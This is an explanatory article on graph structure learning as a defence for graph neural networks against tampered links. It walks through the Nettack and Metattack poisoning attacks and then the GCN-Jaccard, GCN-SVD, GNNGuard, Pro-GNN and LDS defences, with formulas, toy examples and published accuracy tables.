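# Learning the Graph Together with the Classifier: A Defence for Graph Neural Networks against Tampered Links

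## How false links mislead a graph neural network, and the idea of learning the graph

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers joined by citations or accounts joined by payments. It computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, describes GNNs as the default model for relational data and reviews their use in twelve domains, including fraud detection and recommendation.

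The reliance on neighbours is also a weakness, because someone who adds or removes a few links can change the model's predictions, sometimes for a node they never touched. Links are often easy to fake. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of credit card fraudsters who evade a GNN-based detector by making a few transactions with high-credit users.

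One family of defences, called graph structure learning, estimates the graph itself. The defender starts with an input graph, which an attacker may have altered, and infers a second graph, the learned graph, from it and the node features. The classifier then uses the learned graph instead of the input graph.

### Node classification and the GCN

The usual task is node classification with few labels. Every node in a single graph has a feature vector, but the classes of only a small share of the nodes are known, and the model has to predict the rest. In Cora, a widely used citation network, the nodes are 2,708 papers and the links are citations. Each paper belongs to one of seven classes, and its features record which of 1,433 words it contains. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled papers per class, 140 in all.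 The features of every paper and all the citations are available during training.

The links go into an adjacency matrix $A$, an $n$-by-$n$ table whose entry $(i,j)$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if they are not. Fractional entries can express weaker links. Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN), the standard undefended baseline, uses this table twice:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W_0)\,W_1\big), \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde D^{-1/2}$$

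$X$ holds the node features, one row per node. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links each node to itself, so that its own features count. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of the resulting degrees $d_i$, and the two factors of $\tilde D^{-1/2}$ scale the link between $i$ and $j$ by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. Multiplying by $\hat A$ replaces each node's features with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' features. The trainable matrix $W_0$ mixes the features, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second layer takes the same weighted sum again and mixes the result with $W_1$, and softmax turns the final scores into class probabilities. Training adjusts $W_0$ and $W_1$ to raise the predicted probability of the known labels. With two layers, a node's prediction depends on everything within two links of it.

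Averaging over neighbours helps when they tend to belong to the same class. This tendency, called homophily, is measured as the share of links that join nodes of the same class; the opposite is heterophily. Older methods built this assumption into their loss function by penalising different predictions for linked nodes. Kipf and Welling dropped the penalty because links may carry information other than similarity, but a model that averages over neighbours still benefits from homophily and performs worse when someone tampers with the links to reduce it.

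In a toy example, each node has one feature whose sign gives its class, and the model averages that feature over the node and its neighbours. A node with value +1 and three neighbours at +1 averages 1. If an attacker links it to five nodes at −1, the sum becomes 4 − 5 = −1 over nine nodes. The average drops to −0.11 and the node's predicted class changes, although its own feature has not. If the defender gives each false link a weight of 0.2 and leaves the other weights at 1, the weighted sum becomes 4 − 1 = 3, the weights total 5, and the average rises to 0.6. Reducing the weight of the false links is enough to restore the correct class without deleting them, but the hard part is identifying which links are false.

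### Poisoning, evasion and the two standard attacks

A poisoning attack changes the graph before the model trains on it, while an evasion attack changes it after training. Poisoning is the natural threat in this setting, because the model trains on the same graph whose nodes it must classify. A targeted attack tries to get one chosen node misclassified, and a global attack tries to lower accuracy over all the unlabelled nodes. For global attacks, researchers state the attacker's budget as a perturbation rate, which is the number of changed links as a percentage of the links in the clean graph. On Cora-ML, a dataset closely related to Cora with 7,981 links, a rate of 5 per cent means about 400 changes.

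The standard targeted attack is Nettack, which Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced and which still appears among the attacks in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026). For a target node $v$ with class $c_{old}$, the attacker looks for the altered graph that maximises

$$\max_{c\neq c_{old}} \ln Z^*_{v,c} - \ln Z^*_{v,c_{old}}$$

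that is, the lead of the best wrong class over the right one, where $Z^*$ comes from a model trained on the altered graph. Solving this exactly would mean retraining for every candidate change. Zügner and colleagues instead drop the ReLU, which collapses the GCN into $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat A^2 X W)$, and train this simplified model once on the clean graph. The algorithm then makes one change at a time, always the one that raises the wrong class's lead the most. It rejects any change that would visibly disturb the graph's degree distribution. It can also alter node features, though changes to links did more damage.

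Zügner and colleagues allowed the attacker as many changes per target node as the node had links, plus two, which makes five for the node in the toy case. On Cora-ML, the share of target nodes that a retrained GCN classified correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.01. Linking the targets to random nodes of other classes, with the same budget, lowered it only to 0.61, so the choice of false neighbours matters a good deal. Even when the attacker could not change the target's own links and had to act through five of its neighbours, accuracy fell to 0.67.

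*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, the standard global attack. Its objective is bilevel, since it seeks the graph that makes predictions worst after a model has been trained to minimise its loss on that same graph. The method treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter. It trains a simplified GCN for 100 steps, then differentiates the final loss with respect to every entry of the matrix by backpropagating through all of those steps. It flips the single entry that is estimated to do the most damage within the constraints, and repeats the process until it reaches the limit on changes. The attacker does not know the true labels of the unlabelled nodes, so the strongest version uses the simplified model's predictions instead.

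At a perturbation rate of 5 per cent, the GCN's error rose from 16.6 to 24.5 per cent on Cora-ML and from 28.5 to 34.6 per cent on Citeseer, another citation network. Zügner and Günnemann also altered a quarter of Cora-ML's links and tested the weights trained on each version of the graph on the other. Weights trained on the clean graph had an accuracy of 0.85 there and 0.83 on the poisoned graph, while weights trained on the poisoned graph did badly even on the clean one. The damage is in the learned weights, so repairing the graph only after training does not undo it.

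### Why attackers add links between dissimilar nodes

About 80 per cent of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were insertions, and links between nodes of different classes made up 71.4 per cent of all changes. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) reports that insertions also dominated the strongest attacks on every defended model it tested.

The toy case suggests why. Deleting one or all of the node's three true neighbours leaves the average at 1. A deletion only removes supporting evidence, whereas an insertion adds contrary evidence. In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) give a second reason: a new link shifts every feature in the average at once, while a changed feature shifts only one. They also examined Nettack's attack on one Cora-ML paper that had three links. Nettack removed a link to a paper that shared some words with the target and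 added links to two papers that shared none.

Crossing class boundaries explains only part of the damage. Zügner and Günnemann also tried a crude attack that uses all the true labels to delete random links within classes and insert random links between them. At the same 5 per cent, it raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML only from 16.6 to 18.0 per cent. They found slight statistical differences between ordinary links and those inserted by their stronger attack, which tended to join nodes that were far apart, but did not establish why the inserted links do so much damage. A defence based on dissimilarity between linked nodes targets the most visible trait of adversarial links, which may not be what makes them harmful.

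### Three simpler defences

The most direct response is to delete suspicious links before training, as Wu and colleagues do in a method now known as GCN-Jaccard. For two linked nodes with yes-or-no features, the Jaccard similarity is the number of features that both have, divided by the number that at least one of them has. The method goes through the existing links once and deletes those with low similarity, which in the experiments meant exactly zero. It needs little computation, and accuracy on clean graphs barely changed, going from 80.9 to 80.7 per cent on Cora-ML and from 69.5 to 69.6 on Citeseer, after Wu and colleagues had excluded runs with unusually low accuracy. Against Nettack, the share of correctly classified targets rose from 0.025 to 0.600 on Cora-ML and to 0.775 on Citeseer, based on 40 target nodes per dataset. The attacker in these tests also ignored the filter. An adaptive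 attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, can choose false neighbours that share a feature or two with the target.

GCN-SVD uses the matrix as a whole instead of comparing individual nodes. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each weighted by a number, its singular value. In a graph made of communities, a few patterns with large weights describe most of the links, and a stray link between two communities fits none of them well. Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, observed that Nettack's changes show up mainly in the patterns with small weights. They keep only the patterns with the largest weights and train on this low-rank approximation. This loses some genuine detail, and in the experiments in *DefenseVGAE* (2020), GCN-SVD did not always perform well on clean data. The approximation is also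 generally dense, with small non-zero entries for pairs of nodes that were never linked.

*GNNGUARD* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) repairs the graph inside the network. Each layer computes the cosine similarity between the current representations of each pair of linked nodes, then scales these similarities within each neighbourhood to use as link weights. A small trainable function of the weights determines which links to cut. Cutting many links in one layer can make training unstable, so each layer blends its own weights with the previous layer's, in a proportion learned during training. Because the representations change across layers and during training, a link that looked harmless on raw features can lose weight later. Zhang and Zitnik report an average improvement of 15.3 per cent over earlier defences in their tests.

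GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard can only weaken or remove links that the input graph contains, so neither can restore a true link that an attacker deleted. GCN-SVD can in principle partly restore such a link, but it applies its rule only once and doesn't use the classification task to correct the result.

### From reweighting links to learning the graph

Before settling on deletion, Wu and colleagues tried a more ambitious approach, a small-scale form of graph structure learning. They took one Cora-ML node that the GCN classified correctly with high confidence and attacked it with Nettack. The retrained GCN assigned the node to a wrong class with a confidence of 0.998. Then, starting from the attacked graph, they made the link weights trainable and trained again with the same loss. The GCN now gave the right class with a confidence of 0.912. Most of the links between nodes without common features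 ended up with low weights, although the loss had no term for features. One hand-picked node is weak evidence, and they dropped the idea because the extra parameters might hurt scalability and accuracy.

In its general form, the method replaces the input matrix $A$ with an unknown matrix $S$, whose entries usually lie between 0 and 1, and looks for $S$ and the classifier's weights $\theta$ together:

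$$\min_{\theta,\,S}\; \mathcal L_{task}(\theta, S, X, Y_L) + \lambda\, R(S, A, X)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the known labels $Y_L$, computed with $S$ in place of $A$. The second is a penalty that expresses what the defender believes about a clean graph, for instance that it has few links, joins nodes with similar features, or stays close to the input graph because an attacker can make only a few changes. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the classification loss. The penalty is needed because Cora's 140 labels are too few to determine which of its roughly 3.7 million pairs of papers should be linked.

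Methods also differ in when they solve for $S$. A defender can first learn the graph from the penalty alone, then train the classifier on the result. GCN-Jaccard and GCN-SVD follow this order, except that they modify the graph by a fixed rule instead of learning it. This approach is simple, but Jin and colleagues point out that a graph chosen without regard to the task may suit it poorly. A defender can instead learn the graph and the classifier together, adjusting both $S$ and $\theta$ on the combined loss at every training step. A third option is to alternate, holding the graph fixed while improving the classifier for a few steps, then holding the classifier fixed while improving the graph. Pro-GNN, the method of Jin and colleagues, does this. In both joint and alternating training, classification errors can guide changes to the graph, which is risky early on because the classifier has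 itself been trained on the poisoned links.

### The floor: a classifier that ignores the links

There is a much cheaper way to be safe from false links, which is to use none. A feature-only baseline classifies each node from its own features, with logistic regression or a small ordinary neural network. No change to the links can affect it, at any perturbation rate. (An attacker who alters the features is another matter.)

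What it gives up is the information in the graph. Kipf and Welling measured both sides on the same data:

| Dataset | Feature-only network | GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 46.5% | 70.3% |
| Cora | 55.1% | 81.5% |
| Pubmed | 71.4% | 79.0% |

These are accuracies on clean graphs, and the gap between the columns is all that a defence has to protect. On Citeseer, Zügner and Günnemann found that changing just 5 per cent of the links pushed the GCN's accuracy below that of a logistic regression on the features alone. If a defence raises the GCN's accuracy under attack but leaves it below that of the logistic regression, deleting every link and using only the features would be more accurate. Comparing a defence only with an undefended GCN hides this, and makes the defence look better as the attack gets stronger.

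Graph structure learning can in principle match a feature-only network, because if every entry of $S$ is zero, $\hat A$ becomes the identity matrix and the GCN uses only the features. If $S$ equals $A$, the result is the undefended GCN. A good learned graph should do better than both when the input graph is partly false, but the objective does not guarantee that training will find one, or that it will produce the empty graph if it does not.

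How much a defence can gain depends on the dataset. On Pubmed the gap is under eight points, so even modest losses on the clean graph can cancel the benefit. Polblogs, a network of political blogs on which both Nettack and Metattack were tested, is at the other extreme. Its nodes have no features, so a feature-only classifier can do no better than guess, and a defence that compares features cannot work.

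## Repairing the input graph: Pro-GNN step by step

Pro-GNN, the method of Jin and colleagues, starts from the input graph and makes every entry of its adjacency matrix a trainable number between 0 and 1. This includes the zeros, so the method can create links as well as weaken them. Because there are so few labels, the learned graph depends mostly on the penalties, and the argument for those penalties is based on how attacks change a graph.

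### What Metattack does to the matrix

One penalty targets the rank of the adjacency matrix, which is the number of its nonzero singular values. Suppose a graph consists of a few groups, with every node linked to itself and to all other nodes in its group, and no links between groups. Nodes in the same group then have identical rows in the matrix, so the rank equals the number of groups. Adding a link between two groups raises the rank.

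Jin and colleagues found that Metattack enlarges the singular values and quickly raises the rank. Removing adversarial edges from the attacked graph lowered the rank faster than removing ordinary ones. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review with the same first author, reports that the rank of the Cora graph rises from 2,192 when clean to 2,263 at a perturbation rate of 5 per cent and 2,321 at 25 per cent.

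These graphs are low rank only in a loose sense. Jin and colleagues used the largest connected part of Cora, which has 2,485 papers, so its matrix can have a rank of at most 2,485. The clean graph's rank is already 88 per cent of that maximum, and the heaviest attack raises it to 93 per cent. On Citeseer, the rank even fell slightly, from 1,902 to 1,888, when the perturbation rate went from 20 to 25 per cent. Rank is a crude measure because it counts a tiny singular value the same as a large one, so a defence has more to gain from using the sizes of the singular values.

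The other evidence concerns features. In the review's measurements at 5 per cent, most links that Metattack added joined nodes with very dissimilar features, and most links it deleted had joined similar nodes of the same class. At 25 per cent, deletions made up 23 per cent of the changes on Cora but 40 per cent on Polblogs, so a defence that only removes links would leave a good part of the damage on Polblogs unrepaired.

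### The objective, term by term

Pro-GNN looks for the learned graph $S$ and the classifier's weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\|A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat L X)+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{GNN}(\theta,S,X,Y_L)$$

where $S$ must be symmetric, with entries between 0 and 1. The defender chooses the four weights $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$.

**Closeness to the input.** $\|A-S\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. Later methods change this term. *Robust Graph Neural Network based on Graph Denoising* (2023) uses absolute differences instead, which tends to leave most entries unchanged and change a few by a lot. *Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning* (2022) also compares the learned graph with higher powers of the input matrix, which describe paths of several links.

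The sparsity term $\|S\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries of $S$. Minimising it pushes small entries to exactly zero, which suits graphs in which most nodes have only a few neighbours.

**Low rank.** $\|S\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Minimising the rank is computationally intractable because rank changes in jumps. The nuclear norm is a convex substitute, which Cai, Candès and Shen (2008), in *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion*, describe as in some sense the tightest one. It penalises singular values as the sparsity term penalises entries. It also directly counters Metattack, which enlarges the singular values, by shrinking them.

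**Feature smoothness.** Written out, this term is

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\left\|\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|^2$$

where $x_i$ is the feature vector of node $i$ and $d_i$ its degree in the learned graph. A strong link between nodes with very different features is expensive. Dividing by the square roots of the degrees keeps nodes with many links from dominating the sum.

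**Classifier loss.** $\mathcal L_{GNN}$ is the classification loss on the known labels, computed on the learned graph.

Some of these terms are easy to solve by hand. Take closeness, sparsity and smoothness alone, and leave out the degree scaling. Each entry can then be minimised separately, and the result is

$$S_{ij}=A_{ij}-\frac{\alpha}{2}-\frac{\lambda}{4}\|x_i-x_j\|^2$$

with negative values replaced by zero. Sparsity takes the same amount off every link, true or false. Smoothness takes more off links between dissimilar nodes, so it acts like a gradual version of GCN-Jaccard. Neither can create a link, because both push an entry that starts at 0 further down. Only the nuclear norm and the classifier loss, which depend on many entries at once, can restore a link that the attacker deleted.

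*Estimation of Simultaneously Sparse and Low Rank Matrices* (Richard, Savalle and Vayatis, 2012) had already combined closeness, sparsity and the nuclear norm to clean noisy matrices. Richard and colleagues tested the method on Facebook friendships at one university after flipping some links at random, and scored how well it told true links from false ones (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). With 5 per cent of links flipped, the combined penalty and the nuclear norm alone both scored 0.929. With 20 per cent flipped, the combined penalty scored 0.900 and the nuclear norm alone scored 0.885. They also proved a bound on the error, but the proof assumes that the noise in each entry is independent and averages zero. An attacker who picks the most damaging links doesn't produce such noise, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to Pro-GNN.

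### One round of the algorithm

Gradient descent works for the closeness, smoothness and classifier terms. The sparsity term and the nuclear norm are harder, because they have kinks exactly where an entry or a singular value reaches zero, and ordinary gradient steps tend to jump back and forth across a kink without settling on it. Pro-GNN uses proximal steps for these two. For a matrix $Z$ and a penalty $R$, the proximal step returns

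$$\mathrm{prox}_R(Z)=\arg\min_S\ \tfrac12\|S-Z\|_F^2+R(S)$$

which is the best compromise between staying near $Z$ and lowering the penalty.

For the sparsity term, the step moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If the amount is 0.3, an entry of 0.63 becomes 0.33 and an entry of 0.22 becomes 0. For the nuclear norm, the step computes the singular value decomposition, shrinks the singular values in the same way and multiplies the factors back together. Cai and colleagues proved that this gives the exact minimum.

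Pro-GNN sets $S$ equal to the input graph and $\theta$ to random values, then repeats the following round, in which $\eta$ is the step size for the graph:

1. Take a gradient step on $S$ for the closeness, smoothness and classifier terms, with $\theta$ fixed.
2. Shrink the singular values of $S$ by $\eta\beta$.
3. Shrink the entries of $S$ by $\eta\alpha$.
4. Project $S$ back into the allowed range: average it with its transpose to make it symmetric, then set negative entries to 0 and entries above 1 to 1.
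5. Take several gradient steps on $\theta$, with $S$ fixed.

The cycle of a gradient step, two shrinkages and a projection comes from Richard and colleagues, who developed their algorithms for a loss that is convex in $S$. A GCN's classification loss isn't convex in $S$, so Pro-GNN isn't guaranteed to find the best graph. Singular-value shrinkage is also slow on large matrices. *GARNET* (2022) estimates that ten runs on Pubmed with the full decomposition would take 30 days.

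### Four nodes and one false link

A four-node graph shows what the nuclear norm can and can't repair. Nodes 1 and 2 are linked, nodes 3 and 4 are linked, and every node has a link to itself. (Pro-GNN's matrix has no self-links, but they simplify the arithmetic.) The adjacency matrix has singular values 2, 2, 0 and 0, so its rank is 2, one for each pair. If an attacker links nodes 2 and 3, the singular values become 2.62, 1.62, 0.62 and 0.38, and the rank rises to 4.

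Shrinking the singular values by 0.7 leaves 1.92, 0.92, 0 and 0. The rank is 2 again, as in the clean graph, but the matrix is quite different:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\0&1&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}0.60&0.63&0.22&-0.07\\0.63&0.82&0.57&0.22\\0.22&0.57&0.82&0.63\\-0.07&0.22&0.63&0.60\end{pmatrix}$$

The false link between nodes 2 and 3 still has a weight of 0.57, against 0.63 for a true link, so the repair has weakened the true links almost as much as the false one. It has also added two false links, 1–3 and 2–4, each with a weight of 0.22. More rounds wouldn't help, because this matrix, before projection, already exactly minimizes the closeness and nuclear-norm terms for $\beta=1.4$.

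The two surviving patterns explain why. In the stronger pattern, all four nodes have the same sign, so it ties them together. In the weaker one, nodes 1 and 2 have one sign and nodes 3 and 4 the other, so it keeps the pairs apart. The false link raised the stronger pattern's singular value from 2 to 2.62 and lowered the weaker one's from 2 to 1.62. Shrinkage then subtracts 0.7 from both, which is a bigger relative loss for the weaker pattern. GCN-SVD, which would keep the two largest singular values at full size, does slightly better on this graph and leaves the false link at 0.72, against 0.95 for a true one. Both methods restore the rank to 2, but a rank-2 matrix can describe two overlapping groups as easily as two separate ones.

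Entry shrinkage by 0.3 removes the two new entries of 0.22, but it leaves the false link at 0.27 and the true links at 0.33. Removing the false link as well would require an amount between 0.57 and 0.63, which would leave almost nothing of the true links. Shrinkage by 0.3 also brings the rank back up to 4, so the two steps partly undo each other, and the algorithm has to alternate between them.

Features can help separate the true links from the false one. Suppose nodes 1 and 2 have the feature value +1, nodes 3 and 4 have the value −1, and the smoothness term is used without degree scaling. Its gradient is zero within each pair and 2 for every entry between the pairs. If the step size times $\lambda$ is 0.2, the gradient step lowers the false link from 1 to 0.6 and the other entries between the pairs from 0 to −0.4. Singular-value shrinkage by 0.7 now gives 0.62 for a true link and 0.20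 for the false one, and the other entries between the pairs stay negative. Shrinking the entries by 0.25 removes the false link and leaves the true ones at 0.37, and the projection sets the negative entries to zero. The learned graph again has two separate pairs. If nodes 2 and 3 had the same feature value, the smoothness term would not have changed the link between them.

### Results against Metattack

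Jin and colleagues tested Pro-GNN in 2020 on Cora, Citeseer, Polblogs and Pubmed. They used a random 10 per cent of the nodes for training, 10 per cent for validation and 80 per cent for testing, and averaged ten runs. Metattack changed between 0 and 25 per cent of the links; on Pubmed they used an approximation of it that needed less memory and time. The attack was non-adaptive. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* later tested attacks designed for Pro-GNN and found it less robust than these tests had suggested.

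Accuracy on Cora, in per cent, was as follows:

| Perturbation rate | GCN | GCN-SVD | GCN-Jaccard | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| 5% | 76.6 | 78.4 | 79.1 | 82.3 |
| 10% | 70.4 | 71.5 | 75.2 | 79.0 |
| 15% | 65.1 | 66.7 | 71.0 | 76.4 |
| 20% | 59.6 | 58.9 | 65.7 | 73.3 |
| 25% | 47.5 | 52.1 | 60.8 | 69.7 |

Without an attack Pro-GNN was half a point below the GCN, so the defence cost very little. At 25 per cent it was 22 points ahead. The feature-only baseline is the fairer comparison at that rate, and Jin and colleagues ran one in the form of a GCN with an empty graph:

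| Dataset | GCN | Feature-only | Pro-GNN | Pro-GNN's lead over feature-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 47.5 | 62.1 | 69.7 | 7.6 |
| Citeseer | 56.9 | 63.8 | 69.0 | 5.2 |
| Polblogs | 49.2 | 51.8 | 63.2 | 11.4 |
| Pubmed | 75.5 | 84.1 | 86.8 | 2.6 |

The feature-only baseline beat the GCN on all four datasets. On Cora it also beat GCN-Jaccard, so ignoring the links at that perturbation rate worked better than using GCN-Jaccard. Pro-GNN beat the baseline on all four datasets, which means it recovered useful information from the damaged links.

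On Pubmed, Pro-GNN's accuracy fell only from 87.3 per cent on the clean graph to 86.8 per cent under the heaviest attack. But there was little accuracy to lose, because the features alone gave 84.1 per cent and a GCN on the clean graph reached only 87.2 per cent.

Polblogs has no node features, so Jin and colleagues ran Pro-GNN without the smoothness term. At a 5 per cent perturbation rate, this version scored 93.3 per cent, while the GCN fell to 73.1 and GCN-SVD to 89.1. Low rank and the other remaining terms can therefore be enough on a suitable graph under a light attack. On the clean graph, however, this version scored 2.5 points below the GCN's 95.7, and at a 25 per cent perturbation rate its accuracy dropped to 63.2, with a standard deviation of 4.4 across runs.

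Scores for the competing methods vary a lot between experiments, so the ranking in the tables is less certain than it looks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, a review that used the same split proportions and five runs, reports 72.5 per cent for GCN-Jaccard on Citeseer under Metattack at a 25 per cent perturbation rate. In the Pro-GNN experiments, GCN-Jaccard scored 59.9 per cent at that rate and Pro-GNN scored 69.0. The attack was if anything more damaging in the review, where the undefended GCN fell to 44.3 per cent, compared with 56.9 in the Pro-GNN experiments. The two sets of runs aren't directly comparable, but GCN-Jaccard's scores differ between them by more than 12 points, which is larger than Pro-GNN's lead over it.

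### Nettack and random links

To test Pro-GNN against Nettack, Jin and colleagues targeted test nodes with more than ten links and allowed one to five changes per node. Pro-GNN was the most accurate method in most cases as the number of changes grew. On Citeseer, with five changes per node, it improved on the GCN by 23 per cent and on the other defences by 11 per cent.

This is a fairly weak version of the attack. Zügner and colleagues allow as many changes as the target has links, plus two, which would be at least thirteen for these nodes. Nodes with many neighbours are also harder to attack, as Wu and colleagues observed, because each false neighbour makes up a smaller part of the average.

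Jin and colleagues also added random false links, up to the number of links in the clean graph. Pro-GNN had the highest accuracy throughout. Random links are easier to defend against than Metattack's, but they are closer to the noise that the sparse and low-rank method was originally designed to remove.

Jin and colleagues also examined the learned weights, because high accuracy doesn't prove that the method found the false links. On Pubmed and Polblogs under Metattack, false links ended up with much smaller weights than ordinary ones. The smoothness term played no part in the Polblogs result, so the remaining terms separated true links from false ones on that graph. The nuclear norm failed to do this in the four-node case. A real community has many links that reinforce the same large patterns, and a single link between two communities affects those patterns less than it does among four nodes.

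### Which terms do the work

Jin and colleagues tested the terms one by one on Cora and Citeseer at different perturbation rates. In each test, they kept the closeness term, switched on one other term and set the remaining weights to zero.

Sparsity alone helped little under light attacks and beat the GCN only under heavy ones. The formula for single entries explains why. With $\beta$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ at zero, every link in the input graph gets the same weight, $1-\alpha/2$. The sparsity term therefore weakens true and false links equally, which moves the GCN towards the feature-only baseline. This helps only when the graph is badly damaged.

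The nuclear norm alone and smoothness alone both did much better than the GCN, and the nuclear norm was the best single term. On Cora at a 10 per cent perturbation rate, a well-chosen $\beta$ improved accuracy by more than 10 per cent over leaving out the nuclear norm. Without the nuclear norm, Pro-GNN would be roughly level with the undefended GCN.

Removing the smoothness term from the full Pro-GNN method made little difference on Cora up to 15 per cent, and slightly improved accuracy on the clean graph. At 20 per cent the loss was 4.5 points, and at 25 per cent accuracy dropped from 69.7 to 56.5, below the 62.1 of the feature-only baseline. So the nuclear norm provides most of the defence when there are few false links. When there are many, they form large patterns of their own, and the method needs the features to distinguish these from the real ones. On Citeseer the loss at 25 per cent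 was 2.6 points, and on Pubmed there was practically none.

The four weights also need careful tuning. If $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ is very large, the best solution is an empty graph, and Jin and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply well before that point. Too large a $\beta$ also hurt accuracy. *GARNET* reports that Pro-GNN's performance is very sensitive to these settings, so it uses the published ones. *Training Robust Graph Neural Networks by Modeling Noise Dependencies* (2025), which still uses Pro-GNN for comparison, relies on the released training scripts because the original paper gives no guidance on training.

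According to ChandlerBang's code repository, *Pro-GNN*, the released settings are the same for every perturbation rate on a given dataset. This matters because a defender doesn't know how many links an attacker has changed. Choosing the settings still requires labelled validation nodes, and in the experiments, as many labelled nodes were used for validation as for training.

### Joint against two-stage training

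Jin and colleagues also tested a two-stage version, which learns the graph without the classifier loss. On Cora its accuracy hardly depended on the attack and stayed between 70.6 and 75.4 per cent at every perturbation rate. Joint training started much higher and fell steadily:

| Perturbation rate | Two-stage | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3 | 83.0 |
| 5% | 73.7 | 82.3 |
| 10% | 73.7 | 79.0 |
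| 15% | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| 20% | 73.2 | 73.3 |
| 25% | 70.6 | 69.7 |

In the table, joint training has an advantage of almost ten points on a clean graph and five at a perturbation rate of 10 per cent, but none at 20 per cent. This supports a narrower claim than Jin and colleagues' conclusion that joint training helps against attacks. The classifier loss seems to stop the penalties from discarding links that are useful for classification. The single-term tests fit this reading, since the classifier loss alone worked best under light attacks and got worse as the perturbation rate rose. When many of the links are false, the classifier's errors are a less reliable guide to which links to remove.

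## Inferring links from node features or as probabilities

Pro-GNN adjusts the weight of every possible link directly. Of two other designs from the same period, one gives every possible link a probability and classifies nodes on graphs drawn at random from those probabilities. The other has no parameters for individual links and calculates each link's weight from the representations of the two nodes it joins. The designs use the input graph at different points in the calculation, which determines what an attacker who has altered that graph can still influence.

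### LDS: one probability per link

*Learning Discrete Structures for Graph Neural Networks* (Franceschi, Niepert and colleagues, 2019) introduced LDS, a method that gives each pair of nodes a probability $P_{ij}$ of having a link and adjusts these probabilities during training. To draw a graph $S$, LDS flips a separate biased coin for each pair (a Bernoulli variable), so every link weight in the drawn graph is 0 or 1.

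Pro-GNN fits the graph and the classifier to the same training labels. LDS divides the work between two sets of labels:

$$\min_{P}\ \mathbb E_{S\sim P}\big[\mathcal L_{held\text{-}out}(\theta_P,S)\big]\quad\text{such that}\quad \theta_P=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{S\sim P}\big[\mathcal L_{train}(\theta,S)\big]$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training. For given link probabilities, it finds the classifier weights $\theta_P$ with the lowest training loss, averaged over graphs drawn from $P$. The left-hand part chooses the probabilities that make this trained classifier do best on held-out labels, so a link has to help with nodes whose labels were not used to train the classifier. This requires more labels. On Cora, LDS uses the usual 140 for training, 250 for fitting the link probabilities and another 250 for deciding when to stop.

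An exact average would run over $2^{n^2}$ possible adjacency matrices, so LDS works with samples:

1. Set $P_{ij}$ to 1 for every link in the input graph and to 0 for every other pair.
2. Draw a graph and take one gradient step on $\theta$ with the training labels. Repeat with a new graph each time.
3. After every few such steps, estimate how the held-out loss depends on $P$, take a gradient step on $P$, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
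4. When the training loss stops falling, restart the classifier from fresh weights but keep $P$.
5. Stop when accuracy on the last set of labels no longer improves.

The third step is difficult because a link probability affects the held-out loss in two ways. It has a direct effect, because the classifier averages over different neighbours, and an indirect one, because a classifier trained on different graphs ends up with different weights. To lower the loss, LDS accounts for the indirect effect by differentiating through the last few training steps, the same technique Metattack uses to find the links that raise the loss most. Without the indirect effect, the algorithm reduces to alternating between updating the graph and the classifier, as Pro-GNN does. Franceschi and colleagues tried this simpler version on Citeseer, and differentiating through several steps gave much better accuracy in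 every setting. Going back 20 steps brought no significant further benefit.

### A gradient through a coin flip

A second difficulty is that a drawn link is either present or absent. A tiny change in its probability usually doesn't change the draw, so the ordinary gradient through the draw is zero. LDS uses an approximation called the straight-through estimator. It calculates the loss on a graph with 0-or-1 links, but computes the gradient as if each link's weight equaled its probability. Node pairs with a probability of zero also receive a gradient this way, so LDS can create links that the input graph lacks.

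The approximation is biased, and Franceschi and colleagues derive the bias for a squared loss on a single link. Suppose the loss is $(z-0.6)^2/2$, where $z$ is 1 if the link exists and 0 if it does not. The loss is 0.08 with the link and 0.18 without it, so the best probability is 1. The true gradient is −0.1 at every probability $p$, so gradient descent should always raise $p$. The straight-through gradient averages $p-0.6$, so $p$ settles at 0.6 from either side instead. The estimator goes wrong here because it treats a link of weight 0.6 as possible, although no drawn graph contains one. LDS has no guarantee against such errors, and the argument for using it is its accuracy in practice.

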